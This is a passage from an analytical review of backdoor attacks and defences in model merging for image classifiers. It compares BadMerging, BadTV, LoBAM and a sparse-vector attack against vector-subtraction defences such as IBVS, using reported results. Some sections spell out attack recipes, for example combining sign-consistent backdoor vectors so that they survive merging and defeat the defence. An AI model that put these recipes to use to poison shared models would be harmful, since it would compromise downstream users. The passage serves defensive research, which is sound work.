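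All six rows used the same trigger and varied only the dataset and the label, so the test gives no evidence about whether a vector built from one trigger, such as a white square, can remove a backdoor that uses another, such as a noise pattern. None of the other experiments in the paper or its appendices subtracts a vector built from a different known trigger. The closest ones use triggers reconstructed from the suspect model, which are attempts to recover the attacker's own trigger. Hsu and colleagues did try vectors built from other triggers, without success. In language models, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, found that training away one known trigger suppressed some of the others and left some intact, though they used fine-tuning rather than subtraction.

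Weight disentanglement gives a reason for caution, because the more precisely a vector isolates one trigger, the less subtracting it should affect images with another. If a vector affects only images with trigger A, the model should still assign the attacker's label to images with trigger B after the vector is subtracted.

### BadMerging in a merged model

Abdelraheem and colleagues also tried their method on merged models that contained BadMerging, the attack that remains almost fully effective after merging. They optimised the patch on CIFAR100 and merged the poisoned model with clean models for other tasks, including traffic signs, satellite images and cars. They thought the backdoor might resist subtraction, because an attack built to survive merging may change the weights only slightly.

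Subtracting the vector nearly eliminated the backdoor in both merged models. In the model merged with TIES, a method that drops small weight changes and settles disagreements over sign before averaging, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 99.92% to 0.05% and clean accuracy fell from 74.96% to 74.54%. In the model merged with task arithmetic, the ASR after removal was 0.14%, and clean accuracy fell from 74.02% to 73.50%. These accuracy losses, about half a percentage point each, were smaller than the loss from any removal on a single ViT-B/32 classifier.

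This result is better than the simple theory predicts. BadMerging's trigger is inherent, meaning that it exploits a weakness already in the pre-trained model, so removing the attacker's weight change should not be enough to stop it. But TBAR's vector contains whatever strengthens the merged model's response to the patch, including changes that work through that weakness. Subtracting the vector can therefore push the response below the pre-trained model's original level. If this explanation is right, the success depends on having the exact patch and is little evidence that a vector built from another trigger would work.

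### What a low attack success rate can hide

The ASR counts only the triggered images to which the model assigns the attacker's label. Suppose a defender repairs the traffic-sign detector, but it now classifies stop signs with a yellow square on them as warning signs. The ASR is zero and clean accuracy is unchanged, but the car still does not stop at those signs.

*Don't Shift the Trigger* (2026) reports that this happens with gradient ascent and calls it trigger shifting. Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, trace it to the usual loss function for classifiers. A small step of ascent on a triggered example lowers the target class's score in proportion to 1 − p_target and raises the score of every other class k in proportion to pₖ, where pₖ is the probability the model gives class k. Because nothing in this step favours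 the correct class, the probability goes to whichever alternatives were already most likely, and with the trigger present those may be wrong.

Subtraction begins with the same step, so it could have the same side effect. Researchers could test for this by measuring accuracy on triggered images, or by checking whether adding the trigger changes the model's answer at all, as Chapagain and colleagues do for text classifiers. Abdelraheem and colleagues report only the ASR and clean accuracy, so their results show that the model stopped assigning triggered images to the attacker's label, but not whether it classified them correctly.

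An attacker may also be able to activate the backdoor with a different trigger after the known one stops working. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) tried to remove backdoors from smaller image classifiers by fine-tuning on the true trigger with correct labels. The original trigger stopped working in most cases, but they could often still reach the target class with other patterns, optimised to shift the model's internal features in the same direction as the original trigger had. They optimised each pattern for a single image, which takes more effort than reusing a fixed trigger. They did not test subtraction, but a defender who used it would have the same reason to test triggers other than the known one.

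### When a defender could have the trigger

Abdelraheem and colleagues assume that someone has already identified the attack. Most likely, a deployed model made a strange mistake, somebody kept the input, and an investigator noticed the trigger, such as a sticker. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) describes forensic methods that trace such a misclassified input back to the training examples responsible, and others that recover the trigger from several triggered inputs.

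Tracing training examples requires the training data, which a person merging other people's models does not have. Such a defender can instead try to recover the trigger from the inputs involved in the incident. A visible patch is easy to cut out of a photograph and stamp on 2,000 others, and the class the model wrongly predicts is the target class. Faint noise or a warp is much harder to extract, because the defender rarely has the original picture to compare with. A defender could also learn the trigger from a leaked or published poisoned dataset, or from another victim of the same attacker. The transfer results matter most in that last case, because one victim could build a vector and share it with others whose models perform different tasks, as long as all the models started from the same pre-trained model.

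People who merge models often have a simpler remedy than subtraction. If they still have the separate models, they can add the trigger to some test images, check which model classifies them as the target class, and merge again without that model. This requires no training. Subtraction is worth doing when only the merged weights remain, or when the poisoned model has a skill that the others lack.

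## Subtracting the vector of an unrelated trigger

Most defenders do not have the attacker's trigger, and many do not know whether their merged model has a backdoor. In October 2025, Pawlak and colleagues proposed a defence for such cases, Injection BV Subtraction (IBVS), which subtracts the backdoor vector (BV) of a plain trigger such as a white square. In their tests, IBVS weakened BadMerging, the attack designed to survive merging, but rarely came close to stopping it.

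### Injected and inherent triggers

An injected trigger, such as the yellow square on the stop sign, is a fixed pattern that affects a model only because someone trained the model on it.

An inherent trigger is a patch that the attacker optimises to make the pre-trained model favour a target class. The attacker starts with an arbitrary patch, stamps it on many images, and repeatedly adjusts its pixels. Every contributor can make such a patch because they all have the pre-trained weights. Pawlak and colleagues regard this access as the root of the backdoor problem in model merging.

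BadMerging combines an inherent trigger with poisoned training. Zhang and colleagues first optimise a trigger patch against the pre-trained model, which stands in for the other contributors' models that the attacker cannot see. They then fine-tune the attacker's own model on images with the patch. The patch then works when the attacker's merging coefficient is 0 or 1. But at values in between, such as 0.3, the merged model still doesn't classify some patched images as the target class, because the class boundary is curved.

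To close this gap, Zhang and colleagues mix the features of two models during training:

F = p × g(x′; θₐ) + (1 − p) × g(x′; θ₀)

Here g(x′; θ) denotes the features that an image encoder with weights θ produces for a triggered image x′. The attacker's weights are θₐ and the pre-trained weights are θ₀. At each training step, the attacker draws p at random between 0.1 and 1 to simulate the unknown merging coefficient, and trains the model so that F falls in the target class.

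The two groups differ on how much the patch can do without a poisoned model. Zhang and colleagues found that the patch alone was not enough for a successful attack. Pawlak and colleagues merged only clean models and found that inherent triggers still worked, while injected triggers had no effect. The effect of the inherent triggers faded as more models for the same task were merged, but not when the models were for different tasks. They attribute its persistence across different tasks to how little the other tasks interfere with the attacker's task.

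### Why a white square might weaken another backdoor

Pawlak and colleagues use the term "backdoor transfer" for the effect of one vector on a different backdoor. If adding the vector raises that backdoor's attack success rate (ASR), subtracting the vector may lower it.

They first measured transfer between pairs of BadMerging attacks. Adding the vector of one attack clearly raised the ASR of the other when their patches came from different random seeds or were in different corners of the image. The effect was weaker when the attacks had different target classes or came from different tasks. The backdoor vectors of BadMerging attacks also pointed in more similar directions than ordinary task vectors for the same task did. Pawlak and colleagues conclude that inherent triggers share a common structure. This is plausible because attackers optimise all of them against the same pre-trained model.

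A white square is an injected trigger, so this similarity among inherent triggers does not justify using it. The justification comes from a further experiment, in which adding a small amount of a BadNets vector raised the ASR of BadMerging, but adding a BadMerging vector did not raise the ASR of BadNets.

Pawlak and colleagues do not give a mechanism for the asymmetry. One possibility is that a BadMerging patch, unlike a BadNets patch, already moves images towards the target class in any model descended from the pre-trained one, so a slight increase in the model's sensitivity to patches is enough to make it assign many images to that class. The asymmetry suits the defender, who can easily make a simple backdoor and wants to affect a sophisticated one.

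Transfer also depended on patch size. In tests with patches from 19 to 28 pixels wide, vectors from smaller patches strengthened attacks with larger patches more than vectors from larger patches strengthened attacks with smaller ones. This suggests that a defender who does not know the size of the attacker's patch should build the vector from a small one.

The defence may work less well in practice than in these experiments. A real defender does not know the attacker's target class or task, and transfer between BadMerging attacks was weaker when these differed. The defender's square also probably matched the attacker's patch in size and position, since triggers in the main experiments were 22 pixels wide and sat by default in the bottom-right corner. Position made little difference to transfer, but size did, so the tests were probably easier than defending against a real attack.

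### Results on ten merged models

Pawlak and colleagues merged ten ViT-B/32 models fine-tuned on the same dataset, one poisoned with BadMerging and nine clean, each with a merging coefficient of 0.1. They averaged the results over five target classes. For CIFAR100, these were beaver, dolphin, otter, seal and whale, which are all aquatic mammals and so cover only a small part of the dataset's 100 classes.

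They built defensive vectors from a white square and from a second fixed pattern, which they call a wavelet trigger.

| Defensive trigger | Subtraction coefficient | ASR, CIFAR100 | CA, CIFAR100 | ASR, ImageNet100 | CA, ImageNet100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 27.29% | 89.74% | 84.01% | 85.91% |
| White square | 0.1 | 25.60% | 89.82% | 78.84% | 85.93% |
| Wavelet | 0.1 | 23.55% | 89.77% | 78.59% | 85.88% |
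| White square | 0.3 | 20.65% | 89.58% | 66.83% | 85.53% |
| Wavelet | 0.3 | 16.56% | 89.57% | 65.26% | 85.61% |
| Not specified | 0.5 | 11.10% | 89.06% | 50.74% | 85.20% |

The attack success rate (ASR) falls steadily as the coefficient rises, on both datasets and with both triggers. At a coefficient of 0.5, clean accuracy (CA) drops by only about 0.7 points, but the attack on ImageNet100 still succeeds half the time. The results also vary a lot, with standard deviations of 17 points on ImageNet100 and 9 on CIFAR100, so a defender facing one particular backdoor could do much better or worse than the average.

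Pawlak and colleagues report no control that subtracts a random vector or the difference between two clean models, so it is unclear how much of the drop in ASR comes from similarity between backdoors. BadMerging relies on a carefully optimised patch, and any sizeable change to the weights might disturb it.

**Inside or outside the average.** Pawlak and colleagues do not give a formula for the subtraction. They write that they subtract the vector "during model merging" and call h a "defense merging coefficient", which allows two readings. If h applies outside the average, the result is the θ′ = θₘ − h × v given earlier. If the defensive vector v instead joins the other task vectors inside the average, the merging coefficient of 0.1 shrinks it as well:

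θ′ = θₘ − 0.1 × h × v

At h = 0.5, the defender subtracts half of v under the outside reading but only a twentieth of it under the inside reading.

The accuracy figures favour the outside reading. Replacing one of the ten clean models with a poisoned one adds 0.1 times a backdoor vector to the merge. On CIFAR100, this changed accuracy by only 0.04 points, from 89.70% to 89.74%. Under the inside reading, subtracting half as much of another backdoor vector would have lowered accuracy by 0.68 points, which is hard to believe unless that vector was far longer. Under the outside reading, the defender subtracts five times as much as the attacker added, so a small loss of accuracy is unsurprising.

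If the outside reading is right, the two backdoors matched poorly. A defensive vector identical to the attacker's backdoor vector would undo the poisoning completely at a coefficient of 0.1. Subtracting the white-square vector at the same coefficient lowered the ASR by only 1.7 points on CIFAR100 and 5.2 points on ImageNet100. However, part of the ASR may come from the patch's effect on clean models, which subtracting the attacker's vector would not remove.

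Pawlak and colleagues write in their abstract that the defence "remains effective even when the backdoor threat is entirely unknown". In the appendix, however, they call it "rather a simple defense baseline than a final robust solution" and offer it as a starting point for further work. The results fit the appendix's description better. The defence takes little compute and reduces the risk, but few people would deploy a classifier that an attacker could still fool with half of the triggered images.

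### Combining several vectors into a stronger attack

The same paper contains an attack that largely defeats the defence. Pawlak and colleagues call it a Sparse Backdoor Vector. It uses the attacker's backdoored model and several clean models, all fine-tuned for the same task, and has three steps:

1. Subtract each clean model's task vector from the backdoored model's task vector, which gives k backdoor vectors.
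2. Add the k vectors together.
3. Set the sum to zero at every position where the k vectors do not all have the same sign.

Suppose five vectors have the entries 0.02, 0.01, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.02 at one position. All are positive, so the attacker keeps their sum, 0.10. If one of them were −0.01 instead, the attacker would set that position to zero. This last step removes many of the chance differences between clean models and keeps the differences between the backdoored model and the clean models that have the same sign in every comparison.

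The algorithm adds the vectors instead of averaging them, so the surviving entries are also several times larger than in a single vector. This offsets the dilution in a merge. With k = 5 and a merging coefficient of 0.1, the consistent part of the backdoor is at about half strength in the merged model instead of a tenth.

Size is only part of the explanation. Pawlak and colleagues measured an ASR of 97.21% on CIFAR100 when they chose positions by sign, but only 35.93% when they chose the same number at random. Accuracy on ordinary images barely changed in either case.

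The next table shows what happened when they used IBVS with a coefficient of 0.5 against this attack.

| Vectors combined | CIFAR100, no defence | CIFAR100, after IBVS | ImageNet100, no defence | ImageNet100, after IBVS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary BadMerging) | 27.29% | 11.10% | 84.01% | 50.74% |
| 2 | 55.09% | 26.17% | 98.22% | 84.45% |
| 3 | 79.68% | 47.09% | 99.71% | 96.42% |
| 4 | 91.95% | 64.91% | 99.93% | 99.09% |
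| 5 | 97.21% | 64.91% | 99.99% | 99.09% |

When an attacker combines just two vectors, the ASR after IBVS is 26.17% on CIFAR100 and 84.45% on ImageNet100, almost the same as for ordinary BadMerging without any defence. When the attacker combines four, IBVS has almost no effect on ImageNet100. The attacker needs only a few extra clean training runs and does not have to know that the defender plans to use IBVS.

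The defended results for four and five vectors are identical on both datasets, including the standard deviations and clean accuracy, so one row is probably a copying error. If the five-vector row is wrong, the true ASR on CIFAR100 is likely above 65%, since ASR rises with each vector added up to four. At a coefficient of 0.3, where the rows are not duplicated, subtracting the white square's vector lowered the ASR of the five-vector attack from 97.21% to 94.69% on CIFAR100 and from 99.99% to 99.83% on ImageNet100.

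Results on other networks were mixed. On ViT-L/14, a coefficient of 0.5 cut the ASR of the five-vector attack from 32.21% to 1.06% on CIFAR100, the best result for IBVS in the paper, and from 94.10% to 56.79% on ImageNet100. On ConvNeXt, the ASR of the five-vector attack was still 96.99% on CIFAR100 and 72.98% on ImageNet100 after subtraction.

Ordinary BadMerging had almost no effect on ViT-L/14 in these merges, with an ASR below 0.3% before any defence. Pawlak and colleagues suspect that this is because the attacker's patch is larger than the 14-pixel squares the network divides an image into. Subtracting the defensive vector still lowered accuracy on CIFAR100 by 1.13 points. A defender who does not know whether a backdoor exists would have to accept this loss on every merge.

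Combining vectors also helped backdoors with injected triggers survive merging. Dilution normally reduces the ASR of a BadNets patch to about 0.2%, but with combined vectors it was 12.23% on CIFAR100 and 29.45% on ImageNet100 in the ten-model merges. With six models at a coefficient of 0.2, it was 100% on both. Pawlak and colleagues did not report IBVS results against these attacks, so their tests do not show whether subtracting a white-square vector can weaken a backdoor with a different injected trigger.

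### An independent test on merges of different tasks

All of Pawlak and colleagues' tables for IBVS cover merges of models trained for a single task. Zhu and colleagues (ICML 2026) tested it on merges of models trained for six different tasks. They used it as a baseline for their own defence, LFPM, so they had less reason than IBVS's inventors to get the best results from it.

The default merge combined models for everyday objects (CIFAR100), cars, scenes, satellite images, traffic signs and pets. The attacker contributed the CIFAR100 model but targeted the car task, aiming to have photographs with the trigger classified as "Acura RL". To make the defensive vector, Zhu and colleagues trained a model on ImageNet-1K with a white square as the trigger, then subtracted a clean model trained on the same data. They applied the vector's coefficient outside the merge and set it to 2.0 after tuning.

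Zhu and colleagues tested two attacks, BadMerging and one from *LoBAM* (2024). The LoBAM attack is meant for attackers who only have enough compute for LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. It makes up for the weaker training by amplifying the difference between a malicious model and a clean one. That difference is itself a backdoor vector, and Zhu and colleagues multiplied it by four. They repeated the tests on two other mixes of tasks and on the larger ViT-L/14.

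| Merge | Attack | ASR before | ASR after IBVS | Average CA before | Average CA after IBVS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default, cars attacked | BadMerging | 98.42% | 64.18% | 63.62% | 42.85% |
| Default, cars attacked | LoBAM | 86.12% | 8.56% | 58.36% | 38.77% |
| Second mix, cars attacked | BadMerging | 94.85% | 69.53% | 71.94% | 59.96% |
| Second mix, cars attacked | LoBAM | 92.66% | 19.87% | 65.43% | 62.34% |
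| Third mix, CIFAR10 attacked | BadMerging | 100.00% | 32.92% | 82.10% | 61.84% |
| Third mix, CIFAR10 attacked | LoBAM | 99.81% | 9.11% | 69.12% | 63.02% |
| Default on ViT-L/14 | BadMerging | 85.01% | 90.26% | 64.98% | 58.68% |

In the default merge, average accuracy fell by about 20 points under both attacks, but the drop varied widely between tasks. Under BadMerging, accuracy fell from 85.39% to 79.85% on pets and from 62.16% to 22.53% on satellite images. In the third mix, accuracy on house-number digits fell from 79.19% to 12.65%, hardly better than guessing among ten digits.

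Zhu and colleagues attribute the much larger loss of clean-task performance to the difficulty of separating the weights that carry the backdoor from those that carry the clean tasks. But the size of the subtraction probably matters at least as much. Zhu and colleagues used a coefficient of 2.0, four times the largest that Pawlak and colleagues used, and report no results for smaller values.

The merges were also more fragile. In a merge of six different tasks, each skill comes from only one model, at a coefficient of about 0.3, so a large unrelated change can easily overwhelm it.

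The accuracy figures suggest that this happened. Zhu and colleagues used versions of BadMerging to attack four ViT-B/32 merges that included the car task. These merges recognised between 46.1% and 58.1% of cars before the subtraction and between 44.4% and 44.9% after it, so their final accuracy was nearly the same whatever the merge had contributed.

However, the two groups subtracted similar amounts relative to what the attacker added. The coefficient of 0.5 in Pawlak and colleagues' merges is five times the attacker's 0.1, and 2.0 is 6.7 times the usual 0.3. The ASR also fell by similar proportions, 40% of its original value on ImageNet100 and 35% in the default merge of six tasks. This comparison is rough because the vectors may differ in length, but it suggests that the white square matches BadMerging about equally badly in both settings. A merge of different tasks gives the attacker's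 model a larger coefficient, so the defender has to subtract more, and the clean tasks are less robust to the subtraction.

IBVS did much better against LoBAM, cutting the ASR to between 9% and 20%. The 9.11% in the third mix is probably as low as the ASR can get, because a tenth of CIFAR10's test images belong to the target class.

The fragility of LoBAM's backdoor may explain the result in the default merge, where the four other defences that Zhu and colleagues tried each left an ASR below 8% and IBVS was the least effective. It does not explain the result in the third mix, where a defence based on adversarial training (training on deliberately misleading inputs) left an ASR of 96.71% and IBVS did better than all the others.

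LoRA may also make backdoors more alike. Zhu and colleagues used it for both the attack and the defensive vector, which restricted both to the same kind of weight change. If so, defenders would benefit from copying the attacker's way of training, but no experiment has tested this separately. The defence against LoBAM also lowered average accuracy by anywhere from 3.1 points in the second mix to 19.6 in the default merge, and Zhu and colleagues do not explain the variation.

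LoBAM's ASR was low after the subtraction because its trigger had mostly stopped producing the "Acura RL" label, but the trigger still disrupted the model's other tasks about as much as before. Zhu and colleagues measured how often the trigger changed the model's answer on the five tasks the attacker was not targeting. In the default merge, it did so for 59.01% of images before the subtraction and 52.74% after it.

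Zhu and colleagues also tried a version of BadMerging whose training makes the features of triggered images similar to those of clean images of the target class. They designed it to get around LFPM, but it also made IBVS less effective. The ASR after subtraction was 80.06%, compared with 64.18% for ordinary BadMerging, and average accuracy still fell by almost 19 points. In another merge, with two attackers, a single subtraction worked much better against one backdoor than the other. It lowered the ASR of the attack on CIFAR10 from 94.34% to 19.16%, but that of the attack on cars only from 89.46% to 66.72%.

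On ViT-L/14, the subtraction raised the ASR from 85.01% to 90.26%. The defensive vector may have had a negative cosine with the attacker's backdoor vector. The subtraction may also have weakened the car classifier, whose accuracy fell from 61.13% to 55.22%, and made its predictions easier for the trigger to change. A defender without the attacker's trigger would see the loss of accuracy but not the rise in ASR.

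## The BadTV test, in which the defensive vector failed

Hsu and colleagues first described BadTV, a backdoor attack, in January 2025. In a revision from the same year, they also tested the defence, building vectors from known triggers and subtracting them from a model poisoned with BadTV. They reported that the attack still succeeded on between 88% and almost 100% of triggered images. This is weaker evidence against the defence than it seems, because they subtracted so little that even a perfectly matched vector might well have failed.

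### One task vector with two backdoors

People who download a task vector can add it to teach a model a skill, or subtract it to make the model forget one. An ordinary backdoor works only if the user adds the vector, because subtraction pushes the weights in the opposite direction. Hsu and colleagues wanted an attack that worked either way. They first tried to train a single vector for both cases, but the training loss did not fall. Training a separate vector for each case was easy, but the average of the two had no working backdoor.

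BadTV instead combines two poisoned models, which the attacker trains with different triggers and, by default, different target classes. Write b₁ and b₂ for their task vectors, and w₁ and w₂ for two weights that the attacker chooses. The attacker publishes the vector

B = w₁b₁ − w₂b₂

If a user has a model with weights θ and adds B with a merging coefficient λ, the result is

θ + λB = θ + λw₁b₁ − λw₂b₂

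and if the user subtracts B, the result is

θ − λB = θ − λw₁b₁ + λw₂b₂

Adding B activates the first backdoor, and subtracting it activates the second. The attacker trains the first model on an ordinary poisoned set, so b₁ also contains the skill that the attacker advertises. The attacker trains the second model only on triggered images, to preserve that skill in B.

The main tests used GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs in 43 classes. Adding a BadTV vector made with BadNets patches gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 99.98% and a clean accuracy (CA) of 97.88%. Subtracting it gave an ASR of 100% and a CA of 5.70%. A user who subtracted the vector to make the model forget traffic signs would expect the low accuracy.

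The 100% is less impressive than it sounds, because CA after subtraction was exactly 5.70% for BadNets, WaNet and a third kind of trigger. This suggests that the model gave every image the same label, with or without a trigger. Training only on triggered images could cause this, since they all have the same label. Blend triggers can produce a more selective backdoor. With weights of 0.1 and 1, subtracting the Blend version left CA at 98.20% and gave an ASR of 100%, while subtracting the BadNets version gave a CA of 76.49% and an ASR of 41.15%.

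Merging normally involves only addition, so the second backdoor stays inactive and the defender has to deal only with the first. The first backdoor uses an injected trigger, unlike BadMerging, and a large weight (1.76 for BadNets) makes it stronger. Hsu and colleagues compared the two attacks by merging a poisoned traffic-sign model with a CIFAR100 model at a coefficient of 0.3. The ASR was 99.33% for BadTV and 100% for BadMerging, while accuracy on clean traffic signs was 97.81% and 86.11%, respectively. Part of the accuracy gap may arise because they poisoned 5% of the training data for BadTV and 50% for BadMerging.

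### The defensive-vector experiment

Hsu and colleagues tested defensive vectors with MNIST (handwritten digits) as the clean task and CIFAR100 as the poisoned task. After they subtracted the defensive vector with a coefficient of 0.1, the attack success rate (ASR) was 88.05% for BadNets and 99.80% for Blend. They concluded that the defence does not work.

They report no other coefficient. As calculated earlier, a coefficient of 0.1 can remove at most a tenth of a full-strength backdoor unless the defensive vector is longer than the attacker's. It may be longer, since b₁ and b₂ differed about tenfold in length in the models they tested, but they do not give its length.

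**The printed formula.** The formula that Hsu and colleagues give for the defended model subtracts both the attacker's vector and the defensive vector v:

θ′ = θ₀ − B − 0.1 × v

If v were identical to B, the formula would leave −1.1B. The defence would then make the attack 10% stronger, because the formula subtracts both the attack and the defensive vector. If Hsu and colleagues in fact added the attack and the first minus sign is a mistake, a perfect match would leave 0.9B. The formula also has no term for the MNIST vector, although the results list MNIST as the clean task. Hsu and colleagues do not comment on either point, so it is unclear exactly which model they tested.

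The results do not include the ASR without the defence. Elsewhere in the same version, Hsu and colleagues report an ASR of 99.93% for an undefended merge of the same two tasks, with BadNets triggers in 5% of the training images. If the other settings were the same, subtracting the vector lowered the ASR by nearly 12 points, which would be a respectable effect for such a small coefficient.

That comparison is unreliable, though, because the undefended ASR varied widely. Merging the poisoned CIFAR100 model with a traffic-sign model instead gave an ASR of 56.25% with 5% of the images poisoned and 99.99% with 10%. Merging it with a house-number model gave 30.58% at the 5% rate. A 12-point difference between two merges could therefore come from something other than the defence.

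The meaning of the result also depends on which trigger the defender used, and Hsu and colleagues do not specify whether it was the attacker's. If it was, the result would conflict with that of Abdelraheem and colleagues, who used the attacker's trigger to remove backdoors almost completely, although they tuned the coefficient. If the triggers were different, the experiment would test whether the defense transfers from one trigger to another.

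**Copying the attack's recipe.** A defender who built v in the same way as BadTV would create a new problem. Write d₁ and d₂ for the task vectors of the defender's two poisoned models. The defended model would then be

θₘ − hv = θₘ − hw₁d₁ + hw₂d₂

The last term adds the defender's second backdoor to the merged model. At h = 0.1 this backdoor would probably be too weak to matter, but a coefficient large enough to cancel a real attack could also make it work. The merged model might then have a working backdoor even if every contributor was honest.

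Even an exact copy of the attacker's vector could be dangerous if the defender subtracted too much of it. Suppose the merge contains 0.3B and the defender subtracts 1.1B. This leaves −0.8B, the same as subtracting a BadTV vector with a coefficient of 0.8, so the first backdoor is gone but the second is active. Both cases follow from the design of the attack, but Hsu and colleagues tested neither. A defensive vector built from a single trigger avoids the first problem.

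### The later version and its test of IBVS

CISPA, a German research centre for information security, lists Hsu and colleagues' work as a paper at CCS, a computer security conference, dated 15 November 2026. The version prepared for a 2026 conference replaces the original experiment with a test of IBVS, Pawlak and colleagues' defence.

The defender made the vector from a backdoored CIFAR100 model and subtracted it with a coefficient of 0.5. The attacker's task was classifying traffic signs, and the user added the attacker's vector with a coefficient of 0.8. Using different tasks is closer to a real defender's position than having both sides train on the same one. Hsu and colleagues tried five kinds of trigger, with both of the attacker's weights set to 1 or to 1.5. The Dynamic trigger is a small patch that appears in random positions. The Narcissus trigger is a faint pattern optimised to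 resemble the target class. The attacker adds this pattern to training images without changing their correct labels.

| Trigger | ASR without defence, weights 1 | ASR after IBVS, weights 1 | ASR after IBVS, weights 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.31% | 5.92% | 87.46% |
| Blend | 99.85% | 100% | 99.98% |
| WaNet | 99.65% | 95.46% | 98.69% |
| Dynamic | 99.78% | 99.98% | 100% |
| Narcissus | 98.99% | 83.02% | 84.39% |

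The undefended figures come from a separate test in the same paper, so the comparison is only approximate. IBVS nearly eliminated the BadNets attack when the weights were 1, but most of the attack returned when the attacker raised them to 1.5. It had little or no effect on Blend, WaNet and Dynamic. Hsu and colleagues conclude that IBVS "can mitigate only specific attacks", and only when the attacker's weights are fairly low.

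The BadNets backdoor may have been easier to disturb. It is hard to explain the result by one patch's vector cancelling another patch, because the Dynamic trigger is also a patch and it survived completely.

This is better evidence against the defence than the original experiment, because the coefficient was five times larger. But the coefficient was still small compared with the attack's. With weights of 1, the user added 0.8 times b₁ and the defender subtracted 0.5 times v, a ratio of about 0.6. With weights of 1.5, the ratio was about 0.4. The ratios in the earlier tests of IBVS reached 5 and 6.7. These ratios aren't adjusted for differences in the lengths of the vectors, but the gap is large.

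The defensive vector may also have been a poor example of IBVS, in which the clean and backdoored models should share a task. Hsu and colleagues write that they obtained the vector using clean models trained on MNIST, satellite images, cars, CIFAR10 and house numbers. If this is literally true, the clean models had learned different tasks from the backdoored one, and the difference would contain a lot of ordinary task learning. The description may instead be imprecise, and those five models may have made up the user's merged model. Hsu and colleagues do not report clean accuracy after the subtraction, which could have helped to settle the question.

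### A larger subtraction within the attack itself

The 2026 version also contains a more informative test of subtraction, although Hsu and colleagues do not present it as one. When a user adds a BadTV vector, the formula subtracts w₂b₂ from a model that contains the backdoor in w₁b₁, just as a defender would subtract the vector of an unrelated trigger. The two BadNets triggers had the same pattern but sat in opposite corners of the image, and the two Blend triggers used different patterns.

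Hsu and colleagues varied the weights to see how sensitive their attack was to them. The next table shows their results for traffic signs when the user adds the vector, so w₂ acts as a subtraction coefficient.

| w₁ (backdoor added) | w₂ (other backdoor subtracted) | BadNets ASR | BadNets CA | Blend ASR | Blend CA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 99.95% | 98.99% | 100% | 99.31% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 98.74% | 99.10% | 100% | 99.27% |
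| 1 | 1 | 99.31% | 98.33% | 99.85% | 99.24% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.99% | 94.89% | 99.94% | 99.07% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 10.45% | 96.13% | 98.86% | 97.73% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.59% | 93.91% | 94.90% | 97.58% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.12% | 86.75% | 89.56% | 97.10% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.00% | 62.76% | 14.70% | 94.20% |

With w₁ at 1, subtracting 0.1, 0.5 or 1 times the other vector had almost no effect on the BadNets attack. Subtracting 2 times the vector reduced the attack's ASR to 0.99% and lowered clean accuracy by about four points. Testing only the original experiment's coefficient of 0.1 would have made subtraction appear ineffective.

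Blend was much harder to remove. The largest subtraction had no effect on a full-strength Blend backdoor. It lowered the ASR of a half-strength one from 98.86% to 14.70% and clean accuracy by 3.5 points. So a vector built from one Blend pattern can weaken a backdoor that uses another, at least when the defender subtracts four times as much as the attacker added.

These results make the defence look better than it would be in practice, because both vectors came from the same dataset and the same kind of trigger, and a real defender would have to guess the dataset and the trigger type. There was also no control with a random vector, and the BadNets attack looks fragile even without much subtraction. With w₂ at only 0.1, halving w₁ cut its ASR from 99.95% to 10.45%, so almost any large change to the weights might have stopped it working.

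Hsu and colleagues chose the two backdoors to interfere as little as possible. They compared the outputs of models carrying b₁ and b₂ and found a correlation of −0.0065, where 0 means no linear relationship. Using the same target class for both backdoors usually raised the correlation. For two Blend triggers on traffic signs, it was 0.184 with a shared target class and 0.08 with different ones. On CIFAR100, the corresponding figures were 0.32 and 0.26. If a higher correlation makes cancellation easier, guessing the target class correctly would help a defender, but the differences in correlation are small.

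### Lower coefficients and more clean tasks

Hsu and colleagues tested two other defences in the 2025 revision, neither of which needs a defensive vector. The first was to lower the merging coefficient. They merged a poisoned model with a clean one, using Blend triggers and poisoning the CIFAR100 model in one case and the traffic sign model in the other. In one set of results, a coefficient of 0.2 reduced the ASR but made clean accuracy nearly 20% lower than at 0.4 and above. At 0.4, the ASR was back to around 90%. In another set, the ASR stayed above 95% at every coefficient from 0.2 to 1.2. The same happened when they merged an MNIST model poisoned with BadNets triggers with a clean CIFAR10 model.

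They conclude that lowering the coefficient is not a reliable defence. The weights in the table above provide another check, because halving both w₁ and w₂ is equivalent to halving λ. For BadNets, reducing both weights from 1 to 0.5 lowered the ASR from 99.31% to 0.59% and clean accuracy from 98.33% to 93.91%. This worked better than expected from the MNIST result. For Blend, the same change left the ASR at 94.90%. Cutting both Blend weights to 0.1 stopped the attack, lowering the ASR to 0.94%, but accuracy on traffic signs fell to 55.84%, which would remove most of the user's reason for merging the model.

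An attacker can also use larger weights to keep the backdoor effective if a user lowers the coefficient. With both BadNets weights at 2, the ASR was 99.64%, and it would still be 99.31% if the user halved the coefficient. The larger weights reduced clean accuracy at the original coefficient to 94.92%, compared with 98.33% for weights of 1, but a user might not notice this without a backdoor-free version of the model for comparison.

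The second defence was to add more clean task vectors, in the hope of diluting the backdoor. Hsu and colleagues merged one BadTV vector with one to seven clean ones, using Blend attacks on MNIST and CIFAR100. At a coefficient of 0.3, the extra vectors lowered the ASR only slightly, and accuracy stayed at around 80%. At 0.8, the ASR fell more, but the clean tasks lost so much accuracy that the merged model was useless.

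In the ten-model averages, each extra model reduced the attacker's coefficient. In this test the coefficient was fixed at 0.3 or 0.8, so adding clean vectors did not shrink the attacker's weight change, and any protection had to come from interference between the tasks. With eight vectors at 0.8 each, the coefficients sum to 6.4, which probably explains the collapse in accuracy. Averaging the same eight models would have given the attacker a coefficient of 0.125, well below the 0.2 at which the ASR had already begun to fall in some two-model merges.

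## Why a vector built from one trigger can miss another backdoor

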